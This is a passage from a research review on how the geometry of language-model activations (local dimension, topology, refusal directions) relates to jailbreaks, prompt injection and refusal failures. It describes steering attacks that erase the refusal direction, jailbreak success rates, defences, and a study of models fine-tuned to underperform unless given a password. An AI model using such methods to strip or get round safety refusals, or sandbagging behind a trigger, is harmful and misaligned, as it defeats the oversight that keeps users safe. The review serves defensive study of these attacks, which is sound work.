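*CurvaLID* (Yung, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses local dimension without looking inside the model it protects. It trains a small separate network to identify which of four collections of ordinary prompts a prompt came from. One layer of this network represents the whole prompt as a single point, and CurvaLID estimates the local dimension around that point from its nearest neighbours. The average local dimension was 19.5 for attacks and 3.5 for ordinary prompts.

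The paper's estimator uses the average distance $\mu$ to the neighbours and the distance $w$ to the furthest of them. When the density is constant, $\mu/(w-\mu)$ equals the dimension. The printed formula also multiplies this by the number of neighbours, which would make every value too high by the same factor. If the code does the same, 19.5 and 3.5 aren't dimensions, though the value for attacks would still be more than five times the other.

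CurvaLID combines local dimension with curvature, which it measures from the angle between successive word vectors inside its small network. Curvature there was at least 30% higher for attacks than for ordinary prompts, but only about 10% higher in the raw word vectors. A classifier using both measures correctly labeled 99.2% of 2,519 prompts and caught every attack.

There are good reasons to doubt that CurvaLID recognises attacks as such. The small network learned to sort four collections of ordinary prompts, so it probably packs each into a tight group, and unfamiliar prompts will land between the groups. Two of the tests point to this explanation. One of the four sets of "attacks" consisted of altered mathematics problems that make a model give wrong answers, which has little to do with safety training. In another test, CurvaLID detected 99.3% of harmful prompts in nine languages other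 than English. But the harmless prompts came from the same English-language collections as before, so the classifier could have done well just by separating English from other languages.

Yung and colleagues also measured dimension within a single prompt, as Viswanathan and colleagues did, but this didn't separate attacks from ordinary prompts. They represented each word with vectors from RoBERTa, an older language model, and averaged the local dimension around the words. For most datasets the average was around 10, whether or not the prompts were attacks. The nearest neighbours were mostly punctuation and words like "the", and removing these didn't help. A single dimension estimated for the whole prompt had a correlation of 0.92 with prompt length and didn't separate the two groups either.

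This needn't contradict the results from Llama, because Viswanathan and colleagues used longer prompts, a larger model and a value for every layer. But it suggests that a single number per prompt isn't enough, and that anyone reporting a difference in dimension should first rule out prompt length as the cause.

### Persistent homology

Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, studied the shape of activation clouds with persistent homology, a method from topology. The method links every pair of points closer than some threshold and fills in a triangle wherever three points are all linked. As the threshold rises, separate pieces join, and loops appear and later fill in. The method records the threshold at which each event happens. It can show whether a cloud has many small gaps or a few large ones, but it doesn't estimate dimension.

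They mainly studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads for a user. They examined six models with 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters, treating the last-token activations of many inputs as a cloud of points. Clouds from inputs with hidden instructions were more spread out. Their loops appeared later and lasted longer, and there were fewer of them in every model except the largest, where the number showed no consistent trend.

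Fay and colleagues call this "topological compression". The term can mislead, because the points move further apart and no estimate of dimension falls. The fall in the number of loops is better evidence of a change in shape than the spread is, since doubling every distance would spread the points and delay every event without changing the number of loops. The cause of the fall is less certain, because the hidden instructions came from several safety benchmarks and covered many subjects. A more varied set of inputs could change the cloud even if the model didn't process attacks differently.

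A logistic regression based on these measurements was perfectly accurate in all six models. But each example it classified was a cloud of 4,096 activations, all from clean inputs or all from attacks, so this doesn't show that the method can recognise a single attack. To classify single inputs, Fay and colleagues applied standard linear classifiers directly to the activations of Mistral 7B, and these were perfect or nearly perfect from layer 8 onwards. They present topology as a way to understand how attacks and clean inputs differ, rather than as a better detector.

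They also fine-tuned two of the models to do badly on certain questions unless the prompt contained a password. When Llama 3 8B was underperforming, it showed much the same pattern as under prompt injection. Mistral 7B did too in its early layers, but in its deepest layers the loops appeared later when it was answering properly. The pattern is therefore less consistent for this kind of fine-tuning than for prompt injection.

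### The direction of the difference

Fay and colleagues made one measurement close to local dimension. For each input, they took the change in the last token's activation from a baseline run and found the 30 inputs with the most similar changes. They applied local PCA to these neighbours and divided the variance outside the top component by the variance along it. A higher ratio means the neighbours spread more evenly over many directions. The ratio was lower for attacks than for clean inputs in the early layers, and often higher around the middle of the network. They chose 30 neighbours because that number gave the largest difference between the two groups, so the difference is probably exaggerated.

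The studies together don't agree on a direction:

| Study | Cloud | Attacks compared with ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Activations of many images | Higher dimension |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | Tokens of one prompt | Different, direction not reported |
| Yung and colleagues | One point per prompt, in a separate network | Higher dimension |
| Yung and colleagues | Words of one prompt | No clear difference |
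| Fay and colleagues | Last tokens of many inputs | Less even spread in early layers, often more even in middle layers |

In the two clear reports of a higher dimension, Ma and colleagues took all the neighbours from ordinary images, and Yung and colleagues used a network trained only on ordinary prompts. In both cases an attack probably lies outside the cloud of ordinary points, and such a point gets a high estimate even if the cloud's dimension hasn't changed. For example, five neighbours at distances 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.25 and 1.3 give an MLE of about 7.3. If the neighbours stay still and the central point moves one unit away, at right angles to all of them, the distances become 1.41, 1.49, 1.56, 1.60 and 1.64, and the estimate rises to 12.5. These results may therefore show that attacks are unusual inputs, which simpler measures of distance could also detect.

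### Attacks that work and attacks that fail

None of these detectors was trained to predict whether an attack would succeed, and Nikolenko and colleagues explicitly leave the success of attacks out of their study. Viswanathan and colleagues describe their models as pre-trained and apparently used the base version of Llama 3 8B, which has had no safety fine-tuning. If so, the difference they found comes from how a model represents the text and doesn't depend on the model having been trained to refuse.

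CurvaLID can't predict whether an attack will succeed, even in principle, because it gives a prompt the same score whichever model receives it. It would also give the user's text the same score under every system prompt, although Park and colleagues found that the system prompt can greatly change an attack's success rate. Yung and colleagues write that detecting every attack means an attack success rate of zero. This is true if a filter blocks everything it flags, but a rate of zero doesn't show which attacks the model would have refused anyway.

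Lu and colleagues' figures allow a rough check of whether high local dimension goes with successful attacks on image classifiers. They created attacks against one classifier and tried them on another, where only some worked. At the highest confidence setting on CIFAR-10, their figures imply that the detector flagged about 38% of the images that fooled the second classifier and 14% of those that didn't. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it flagged about 35% of the successful images and 56% of the failures. High local dimension was therefore associated with success on CIFAR-10 but with failure on MNIST.

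Fay and colleagues come closest to answering the question for language models. They divided prompt injections in Llama 3 8B into those the model carried out, refused or ignored. In the middle layers, the neighbours of refused attacks were less evenly spread than those of clean inputs. The neighbours of attacks that the model carried out were more evenly spread than those of clean inputs, but so were those of attacks it ignored, which is a safe outcome. The measure therefore distinguishes refused attacks from other inputs, but not successful attacks from ignored ones.

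Even the difference for refusals is an average over groups, and Fay and colleagues don't report how accurately it would predict the outcome of a single attack. The difference might also arise simply because activations at the last input token already encode the refusal. The activations of refused requests would then resemble one another, so their neighbourhoods would be narrow. In that case, local spread would be an indirect measure of the refusal signal that Park and colleagues read from a single direction.

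## Are models with higher-dimensional representations easier to jailbreak?

The clearest comparison of dimension and failure rates across whole models uses image classifiers. Studies of language models test the link less directly, by comparing models of different sizes or by compressing a model's activations and attacking it again.

### The images a classifier accepts

CIFAR-10 pictures have 32 by 32 pixels and three colours, so each is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. Salvatore and colleagues wanted to know how much of this space a classifier assigns to a given class, such as "cat". They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the classifier's confidence in the class passed 90%. They then computed the participation ratio of the resulting images, which measures how many directions share the variance.

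They compared this number with the network's robust accuracy, which is the share of test images it labels correctly after an attacker changes each pixel value by up to about 3% of its range.

| | Robust accuracy | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0% | About 3,060 |
| A moderately robust network | 43% | 1,397 to 3,016, depending on the class |
| The most robust networks | Over 70% | About 250 |
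| Natural images of one class | | About 10 |

The same trend appeared across all 18 networks, and in a smaller group of networks that classify larger photographs.

A simple model explains why a high dimension might make a network easy to fool. Suppose that the accepted images form a solid ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions, placed at random in a space with $D$ axes. The ellipsoid has no extent in the other $D-d$ directions. In each of these, a random image misses it by the difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1, and the square of that difference averages 1/6. In the remaining $d$ directions, the image misses only if it lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge. If $R$ is the ellipsoid's typical radius, the average squared distance is about

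$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left(0,\ \sqrt{d/6} - R\right)^2$$

In a 3,072-dimensional image space, the squared distance from a random image to a low-dimensional ellipsoid is about 500, almost as large as the squared distance to another random image. Salvatore and colleagues give a squared distance of about 50 for a full-dimensional ellipsoid.

The formula gets the direction of the effect right but not the sizes. An attack that changes every pixel value by the permitted maximum moves an image by a squared distance of only 3, so even the full-dimensional ellipsoid would be out of reach. The formula also gives a squared distance of 470 for 250 dimensions and 510 for 10, so a network with 250 dimensions should be nearly as hard to fool as one that matches natural images. In fact, attacks still make the best of these networks mislabel more than a quarter of the test images.

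Measurements on the real networks fit the theory better. The squared distance from random noise to an accepted image was about 600 for the sets with the lowest dimension and close to zero for those with the highest. But the two measurements are not independent. Every sampled image began as noise, so if a network needs only a tiny change to become confident, the sample is still almost pure noise when the search stops. A million images of pure noise would have an estimated participation ratio of about 3,063, and the standard network's images had about 3,060. The high dimension is therefore largely another measure of how easily the network is fooled.

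A test on CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, suggests the same thing. The images that CLIP matched to "a photo of a bedroom" had a participation ratio above 135,000, out of 150,528 possible dimensions, and the images it matched to a string of gibberish had about the same. This would be expected if the images stayed close to the noise they started from.

The correlation also doesn't show that lowering the dimension would make a network more robust, because nobody trained these networks to have a particular dimension. Developers usually make classifiers robust through adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. This could raise the robust accuracy and lower the dimension without either change causing the other.

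For jailbreaks, the larger problem is that Salvatore and colleagues measured a set of inputs, not the activations inside the network. In a language model, the corresponding set would be all texts that lead the model to comply with a harmful request. That set could be enormous even if the activations on ordinary prompts had a local dimension of ten.

### Wider models and steering

The main argument that high dimension harms safety in language models comes from Teo and colleagues. They use "dimension" to mean the model's width, which is the number of entries in each activation vector. They argue that wider models represent safety more cleanly along a single direction. If so, steering attacks, which push the activations along that direction, should work better as developers build wider models.

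Their evidence on width concerns emotion rather than safety, because some of the small models they used have no safety-trained version. They trained linear classifiers to tell from the activations whether a prompt described something pleasant or unpleasant. The classifiers were clearly more accurate in models with more than 2,000 entries per activation vector than in narrower ones. But the wider models also had more parameters, and the models came from several developers who used different training data, so width may not be the cause.

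They also offer a theoretical argument based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of classifiers can fit labels assigned by coin toss. For linear classifiers with weights of limited size $L$, trained on $N$ activations with $D$ entries each, the complexity is at most about

$$L\sqrt{\frac{D}{N}}$$

Quadrupling the width doubles this limit. However, the ability to fit random labels is a sign of overfitting and doesn't show that harmful and harmless requests really lie on opposite sides of a plane. The width enters the formula only because Teo and colleagues assume that activations vary equally and independently in all $D$ directions. Local dimension estimates in the tens suggest that they don't. The formula comes from a more general bound that depends on the total size of the activations, regardless of how many directions they occupy.

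The prediction that wider models are easier to jailbreak does poorly in the available tests. In one of Teo and colleagues' own results, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 refused 11% of harmful requests under a steering attack, while the much narrower 0.5-billion version refused 1% under the same attack. By this measure, the narrow model was at least as easy to steer. However, a separate safety classifier rated slightly more of the small model's answers as safe (27% against 18%), perhaps because weak models often fail to give useful harmful answers.

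*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (Ali, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the other test, on three models from one family. It measured how far steering at a single layer changed the probability that a model would choose a refusing answer over a complying one. The models have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and their vectors have 4,096, 5,120 and 8,192 entries. A curve fitted to the largest effects gives changes of about 0.21, 0.09 and 0.08 respectively, so the widest model was the hardest to steer. A curve with three adjustable numbers will fit almost any three points, so its shape means little, but the order contradicts the prediction. Ali and colleagues suspect that the additional layers of a larger model drown out the change. A choice between two printed answers is easier to measure than the writing of a harmful one, but the result might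 not carry over to writing.

### Size and ordinary jailbreaks

Most attackers can't access a model's activations, only its text input. If width also made models more vulnerable to text attacks, attack success should rise with parameter count, since larger models are usually wider.

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that larger models tended to be safer. The rank correlation was −0.64, though with only seven models this could be chance (p = 0.12). Attacks succeeded 62% of the time against Mistral 7B and 17% of the time against Llama 3 8B. Width can't explain this difference, because both models have vectors with 4,096 entries.

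*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) covers many more models, from 135 million to 5 billion parameters. Size had almost no correlation with average attack success (0.11), but larger models tended to be more vulnerable to two attacks that disguise the request in meaningful text (correlations of 0.44 and 0.50). For plain harmful requests, the larger model did better in the StableLM family. The 12-billion-parameter model complied with 19% of them, while two 1.6-billion-parameter models complied with 61% and 76%.

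The study's explanation is that small models often can't follow an elaborately disguised request. They lose track of it and produce something irrelevant, which counts as a failed attack. If more capable models had higher-dimensional activations, dimension would therefore correlate with the success of elaborate attacks even if it had nothing to do with safety.

Training also changes how size affects robustness. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) compares the computation that attackers and defenders need on tasks such as recognising spam. At every model size it covers, attackers gained more from additional computation than defenders gained from adversarial training. The trend across sizes suggests that defenders might eventually gain the advantage as models grow, which is the opposite of what we would expect if greater width simply made models easier to attack.

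### Compressing the activations

Comparing a model with an altered version of itself avoids many of these problems. Teo and colleagues did this with two defences that force information through fewer dimensions.

The first defence acts on attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens. Attention is split into heads, each of which compares short vectors derived from the activations. This comparison determines which tokens the head takes information from. Llama-2-7B-Chat has 32 heads per layer, and the vectors they compare have 128 entries. The defence uses a random projection to reduce these vectors to 64 entries in one head of each layer.

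The second defence is a bottleneck inserted after the model's first layer. It compresses each activation vector from 4,096 numbers to 2,048, then expands it back to 4,096 before the next layer.

Both defences need further fine-tuning, which includes examples of refusals and could help by itself. Teo and colleagues therefore gave other copies of each model the same fine-tuning without the compression. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests (before the slash) and harmless requests (after it) that each version refused. Ideally, the first number is high and the second is low.

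| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Gemma-1.1-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no attack | 97 / 0 | 92 / 0 | 99 / 1 |
| Original, attacked | 3 / 100 | 41 / 62 | 11 / 91 |
| Control for head projection, attacked | 66 / 91 | 37 / 87 | 14 / 91 |
| Head projection, attacked | 94 / 63 | 90 / 55 | 89 / 76 |
| Control for bottleneck, attacked | 55 / 99 | 0 / 75 | 8 / 98 |
| Bottleneck, attacked | 95 / 30 | 82 / 41 | 23 / 74 |

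For Llama, fine-tuning alone accounts for more than half of the recovery on harmful requests, although the first control varied a lot between runs. Fine-tuning alone did little for Qwen and nothing for Gemma, so compression accounts for most of the recovery in those models. In Qwen, however, the bottleneck raised refusals of harmful requests only from 8% to 23%. A second steering attack, which deletes the refusal direction instead of pushing along it, gave similar results for Llama. The original model refused 7% of harmful requests, the first control refused 47%, and the two defended versions refused 96% and 97%.

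Even the successful defences only partly stopped the attack from making models refuse harmless requests. The attacked Llama with a projected head still refused 63% of them, which would make it useless to many users.

The defences also have drawbacks when nobody is attacking. The next table gives the percentage of harmless requests refused and the percentage of school mathematics problems solved.

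| No attack | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Gemma-1.1-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 / 24.3 | 0 / 50.6 | 1 / 82.0 |
| Control for head projection | 4 / 22.1 | 3 / 39.8 | 9 / 81.5 |
| Head projection | 28 / 1.9 | 25 / 14.8 | 12 / 27.7 |
| Bottleneck | 0 / 21.1 | 7 / 45.4 | 3 / 27.8 |

Projecting a head in each layer destroyed most of the models' mathematical ability and made two of them refuse a quarter or more of harmless requests. Some of the protection may therefore come from damage that makes the models refuse more requests of every kind. The bottleneck did far less damage to Llama and Gemma, which makes the Llama bottleneck the strongest result in the paper. In Qwen, the bottleneck destroyed most of the model's mathematical ability and gave little protection.

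Neither defence helped against an automated search for text to add to the request, an attack that doesn't use the refusal direction. The search succeeded 42% of the time against the original Llama, 43% with the bottleneck and 53% with the projected heads. If a lower dimension made a model harder to jailbreak in general, the success rate should have fallen with both defences.

### Width, projection and local dimension

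Teo and colleagues conclude from these experiments that high-dimensional representations are a weakness, but their follow-up tests suggest that the number of dimensions isn't what matters most. With the projection kept at 64 dimensions, Llama refused between 55% and 94% of harmful requests under attack, depending on which of eight heads they projected. The lowest rate was below that of the control without any projection. Moving the bottleneck from the first layer to the last, without changing its size, lowered the refusal rate from 95% to 45%. The main results use the positions that worked best, so they probably overstate how well a typical projection would defend the model.

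A fairer test of dimension would vary the number of dimensions kept while holding the position fixed, but the paper has no such experiment. The closest one compares projecting one, four and eight heads, and projecting more heads mainly made the model refuse more harmless requests. When projection started from the first head, using four heads instead of one raised refusals of harmful requests under attack from 94% to 96%, and refusals of harmless requests from 63% to 99%. With eight heads, the figures were 96% and 91%, and the model's answers became less coherent.

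It is also doubtful that either defence lowers the local dimension. Random projections of this kind are designed to roughly preserve the distances between points, and nearest-neighbour estimators use only those distances. To the extent that the projection works, the estimate for the projected vectors would barely change. The projection also leaves the residual stream at its full width and changes only what one head receives from it.

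The bottleneck directly restricts the activations to 2,048 dimensions, but that is still far more than the tens of dimensions that local estimators find. It learns during fine-tuning which directions to keep, so it could still change the local dimension, which Teo and colleagues didn't measure.

Width and local dimension can also change separately without any intervention, as they did in Lee and colleagues' Pythia models. A study of width is therefore weak evidence about local dimension, whatever its result.

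A better explanation is that the defences disturb one particular direction. In the defended versions of Llama and Gemma, linear classifiers became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, so the difference between the two groups' average activations is less useful to an attacker. The decline was smaller in Qwen, which would fit the bottleneck's poor result there, but not Qwen's 89% refusal rate with projected heads.

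This is compatible with *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, which finds that refusal is harder to remove when spread over more directions. An attacker who removes one direction can fail when the model never stored refusal along a single direction or when it stored refusal along several. But together the two findings show why "fewer dimensions are safer" can't be a general rule.

### Predicting susceptibility from answers

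Developers may not need a model's activations to predict how easy it is to jailbreak. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, use only the text that models produce, assuming that models which answer the same questions similarly are also similarly easy to jailbreak.

The method first collects every model's answers to the same few questions. A separate program converts each answer into a vector that reflects its meaning, and the distance between two models is the distance between their answers, combined over all the questions. The method then represents each model as a point in a space of usually eight dimensions, so that the distances between points match the distances between answers as closely as possible. It can then estimate a new model's attack success rate from its position relative to models with known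 rates. The eight dimensions describe differences between models and are unrelated to the dimension of any model's activations.

Helm and colleagues tested this on 79 models, using the results of 50 to predict those of the other 29 and repeating this over 200 random splits. A full evaluation took 2,622 questions per model. They mainly tried to identify the quarter of models that were easiest to jailbreak. They scored the predictions by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.25 for a random one.

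With five questions, a model's position gave a score of 0.67, while counting how many of the same five attacks succeeded gave 0.59. Combining the two gave 0.84 with ten questions and 0.94 with fifty. With fifty questions, however, the combined method put 84% of the weight on the count, and its errors were hardly smaller than those of the count alone. The geometry is therefore most useful when a developer can ask only a few questions.

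Two simpler baselines also performed well. One predicts that a model will have the average success rate of other models from the same company, and the combined method needed up to five questions to beat it. The other, borrowed from educational testing, accounts for each question's difficulty. It beat the geometry alone from ten questions onwards, but adding the geometry improved its predictions further.

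Positions computed from answers to harmless questions predicted attack success about as well as positions computed from answers to a typical category of harmful questions. The harmless answers may reveal a model's general manner, including how cautious it is, or which company trained it. Helm and colleagues favour the first explanation, and the method beat the company baseline for most categories of question.

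The results depend partly on what counts as a successful attack. One of the two scorers counted any answer of at least ten characters as a success unless it contained one of 30 refusal phrases, so it would have counted a confused answer as harmful. The other scorer, a language model, gave lower success rates but much the same ranking of models.

The most useful experiment on dimension tested one model, Gemma 3 4B, with 100 different system prompts. The attack success rate ranged from 22% to 80%, although the model's width and parameters stayed the same. The combined method identified the most susceptible quarter of these configurations with a score of 0.73 from ten questions and 0.86 from fifty. A measure with one fixed value per model could not have distinguished these configurations, and the same is true of Park and colleagues' personas. Local dimension would be worth computing under each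 system prompt only if it predicted susceptibility better than asking ten questions and counting the refusals.

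## Does the number of directions that carry refusal predict its failure?

Local dimension, width and spectral measures all describe a model's activations as a whole, but refusal may depend on only one direction. In a model whose activations have five dimensions, refusals might depend on all five. If they fail only when all five are disturbed, that model will be harder to break than one with forty-dimensional activations whose refusals depend on one direction.

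### The single direction

The idea that refusal depends on one direction became prominent with Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found such a direction in each. Erasing it from the activations suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. They calculated the direction as a difference in means:

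$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} h(y_j)$$

Here $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ are harmful requests, $y_1, \ldots, y_m$ are harmless ones, and $h(x)$ is the activation for request $x$ at a chosen layer and token position.

The difference in means can't show how many directions carry refusal, because subtracting one average from another always gives one vector. Suppose requests about weapons move the activations along one axis, and requests about fraud move them equally far along another. With equal numbers of each, the difference in means points diagonally between the two axes, though neither kind of request moves the activations in that direction.

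The evidence for a single direction is therefore the effect of erasing it, which shows that refusal depends on that direction but may depend on others as well. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), which follows the same method, computes a candidate direction at every layer and keeps the one with the largest effect on a refusal score. The score compares the probability that the answer begins with a token typical of refusals, such as "Sorry", with the probability of other openings. A direction chosen this way might control how answers begin more than what they contain.

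Removing one direction also isn't always enough to stop a model from refusing. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) removed one, three or five directions from Qwen3 models and found that they complied with more harmful requests as more directions were removed. Qwen3 8B complied with more than half of the requests after losing three directions but not after losing one, and the paper didn't test two. The requests didn't include jailbreak prompts, so the result doesn't show whether models with more refusal directions resist those prompts better.

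### Directions that depend on one another

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, looked for the directions that safety training creates. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse a range of jailbreaks and recorded its activations before and after. At each layer, they found the matrix $W$ and vector $b$ for which $Wh + b$ best predicts the new activation from the old activation $h$. If training had changed nothing, $W$ would be the identity matrix $I$, so they decomposed $W - I$ into perpendicular directions and ranked them by how much each contributes to it.

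The largest direction predicted refusals accurately in the later layers, and removing it at layer 25 eliminated the fine-tuned model's ability to refuse. The smaller directions responded to wording. At layer 14, one responded to words like "imagine" and "hypothetical" and weakened the largest direction at layer 25, with an influence score of −0.11. Another responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play jailbreaks, and strengthened it, with a score of 0.09. The largest direction at layer 14 scored 0.52. Removing a further direction made the model stop refusing one family of attacks, but it still refused the others.

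Pan and colleagues also suppressed most of the smaller directions while leaving the dominant one alone, and the model again refused less often. This suggests that the smaller directions feed into the dominant one rather than backing it up. However, the model had already been through safety training, so these directions reflect what it learned about recognising jailbreaks and may not describe how it refuses a plain request.

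Additional directions should make refusal more reliable if they are backups, but less reliable if they are all necessary inputs. Suppose that refusal involves three directions, each of which fails on 10% of attacks independently of the others. If refusal needs all three, it fails on $1 - 0.9^3$, or about 27%, of attacks. If any one of them is enough, it fails on $0.1^3$, or 0.1%. A model with only one direction would fail on 10%. Researchers therefore can't predict failure from the number of directions unless they also know how the directions are connected.

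A model can build even a single refusal direction redundantly. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) studied which components in earlier layers build the refusal direction in four models. Intervening on between 28% and 48% of these components reproduced 88% to 101% of the effect of intervening on the residual stream. In two of the models, intervening on all the remaining components had almost no effect. In Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3-4B, it still produced harmful answers to 18% and 35% of the requests, so these two models seem to build the direction more redundantly. Siu and colleagues don't test whether this redundancy makes them harder to jailbreak.

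They also report that about half of the coordinates in the residual stream account for most of the effect. These coordinates all belong to one vector, so their number isn't a count of refusal directions. The coordinates they kept made up 51% to 54% of all coordinates and held 95% of the vector's squared length. In a random vector whose entries follow a bell curve, the largest 55% of entries hold the same share. The concentration they found at this threshold is close to what chance would produce, so it may not be a sign of special structure.

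### Position along a direction

A researcher can also measure where a prompt's activation lies along one of these directions, instead of counting them. Park and colleagues did this with Llama-2-13B. They used the same type of attack for 50 harmful requests, each tested under the default system prompt and five personality prompts, for a total of 300 combinations. They took the activation at the last input token, before the model had written anything, and trained a logistic regression to predict which attacks would succeed. The classifier's AUC was between 0.971 and 0.976, depending on the layer.

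The classifier's weights define a direction, and projecting an activation onto it gives the activation's position along that direction. Park and colleagues averaged the positions under each personality prompt and compared the averages with attack success rates. The correlations were 0.963, 0.983 and 0.952 at three layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, and 0.984 at a late layer of the 7-billion-parameter model.

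These correlations appear to rest on only five points, one per personality. The reported p-value for a correlation of 0.952 is 0.013, which is what the standard formula gives for five points. Six points would give about 0.003. The other p-values also fit five points. With so few points, a correlation of 0.952 is compatible with a true value as low as about 0.44.

The way Park and colleagues found the direction also makes a high correlation likely. They trained the classifier on successes and failures under the same personality prompts, so a personality with many successes tends to have a high average position along the direction as long as the classifier works. Cross-validation guards against memorising individual examples, but every personality still appears in the training data. They call the direction refusal-related, but it separates successes from failures of the same attack rather than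 harmful from harmless requests, because all the requests were harmful.

Park and colleagues ran a better test on 15 role prompts that people had shared online, such as "Philosophy Tutor" and "Performance Engineer". Without retraining on these, the classifier had an AUC of 0.890 for individual attacks. A role's average position correlated with its success rate at 0.61 (p = 0.015), accounting for about 37% of the variation between roles. When they trained the classifier on the role prompts, the correlation rose to 0.85, which suggests that part of what it learns is specific to one style of prompt. The evidence is still useful because the classifier predicts whether an attack will succeed, which the dimension-based detectors don't. But it comes from one type of attack, and Park and colleagues don't claim that position along the direction causes the outcome.

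Measuring position has two practical advantages over measuring local dimension. It requires only one activation, so it also works on short prompts, and it can reveal changes that do not affect dimension. For example, if a system prompt added the same vector to every activation, all the activations could move towards compliance while the distances between them stayed the same. Every nearest-neighbour estimate and spectral measure would then be unchanged. In this extreme case, the success rate could rise sharply without any change in dimension.

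### Detecting harm and refusing it

A model with an intact refusal mechanism can still comply with a harmful request if the mechanism doesn't receive a strong enough signal. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, tested for this in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their test covered 18 languages and used translations of 385 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless request of similar structure. The models generally complied more often in languages with less training data.

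For each language, Ifebi and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the activations to separate harmful from harmless requests. In most languages the AUC was at least 0.85 from the early layers onwards, even in some where the models often complied with harmful requests. In those languages, the activations encoded that a request was harmful but didn't lie far enough along the English refusal direction to trigger a refusal. In two of the languages with the least data, the AUC fell towards 0.5 in the late layers, so those layers apparently no longer encoded whether a request was harmful.

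More refusal directions wouldn't fix that second problem, because directions that depend on the same missing signal fail together. The calculation with three independent directions would then greatly underestimate the chance of failure.

The number of refusal directions also depends on the inputs. Ifebi and colleagues fitted five perpendicular directions in each model and measured the gap between harmful and harmless requests along each. In Qwen2.5-7B, the gap along the first direction was 9.7 in English and 5.3 on average in the other languages. Along the second, the average gap in the other languages was −0.9, meaning harmless requests scored slightly higher than harmful ones. The remaining directions separated the two kinds of request little better. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that refusal across languages is "effectively one-dimensional", although it has several dimensions in English.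 A count made with English prompts could therefore overstate how many directions protect a model in other languages.

The evidence for their account of the two failures is weaker than the evidence for a difference between languages. They counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, so a fluent but confused answer in a language the model barely knows counted as compliance. Across languages, the correlation between the harm signal and the refusal signal was −0.79 in Aya and −0.68 in Llama, but 0.53 in Qwen. If refusals failed simply because a weak harm signal produced a weak refusal signal, the correlation should have been positive in all three models.

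### Whether extra directions make refusal more robust

Two studies changed how models learn to refuse and then measured both the directions and the robustness. In the first, *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, the training data contained refusals with one, four, eight, twelve or sixteen different opening words. The model was OLMo 2 1B, and the prompts were 40 chemistry questions that it would normally answer. Training continued in each case until the model refused about 60% of them. The measure of dimension was the stable rank, which is calculated from the difference between each refused prompt's activation and the average harmless one. If $s_1, s_2, \ldots$ are the total squared lengths of these differences along perpendicular directions, starting with the largest, then

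$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + s_3 + \cdots}{s_1}$$

A stable rank of 1 means all the differences lie along one direction, and a stable rank of 3 means the main direction accounts for a third of the total.

More varied refusal openings raised the stable rank, and removing a single refusal direction then had less effect. The experiment is good evidence that the variety of the refusals changed both quantities, but weaker evidence that one caused the other. The link between them is partly arithmetic, because a higher stable rank means that the main direction holds a smaller share of the total, so removing one direction should do less. The experiment covered only one small model and five levels of variety. It also didn't include jailbreak prompts, so it doesn't show whether a low stable rank helps an attacker who can only type prompts.

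The second study does include jailbreak prompts. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, observe that refusal in current models can collapse when one direction fails, even if other directions are involved. They wanted models to keep refusing after such a partial failure. Their method finds a direction that controls refusal and trains the model to refuse harmful requests with that direction blocked. It then finds another direction and trains again with both blocked, for ten rounds in all. To discourage blanket refusals, the training also keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to the original ones.

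The study tested five models against six kinds of jailbreak prompt. The table shows the average attack success rate before and after training, and how often each model answered 50 harmless questions that sound harmful.

| | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | Harmless questions answered, before | Harmless questions answered, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% | 1.0% | 72% | 46% |
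| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% | 0.5% | 98% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% | 1.1% | 98% | 88% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% | 4.6% | 100% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.5% | 1.1% | 94% | 96% |

The new method cut the average attack success rate across the five models from 28.4% to 1.6%. With four other defences, the rate was between 2.1% and 11.1%. The difference between the new method and the best of these, which trains models to withstand harmful changes to their activations, could be due to chance (p = 0.051). One attack still succeeded 21.5% of the time against Gemma 2 9B with the new method, while three of the other defences held it to 6% or less.

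The main drawback was an increase in false refusals, which rose by 24 percentage points or more in two of the models. The true increase may be larger, because the training data included 200 other questions from the same collection as the 50 in the test. Average accuracy on general knowledge and reasoning tests fell by less than one point in every model.

These results alone don't show that having several refusal directions made the difference, since the models also received a lot of extra training on refusals. Coalson and Hong trained another version in which each round blocked only the newest direction, so the model could still rely on the earlier ones. Of these studies, this comparison comes closest to a causal test. In Gemma 2 2B, the four strongest attacks succeeded about one-fifth as often when all the directions were blocked together as when only the newest was blocked, with similar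 performance on harmless requests.

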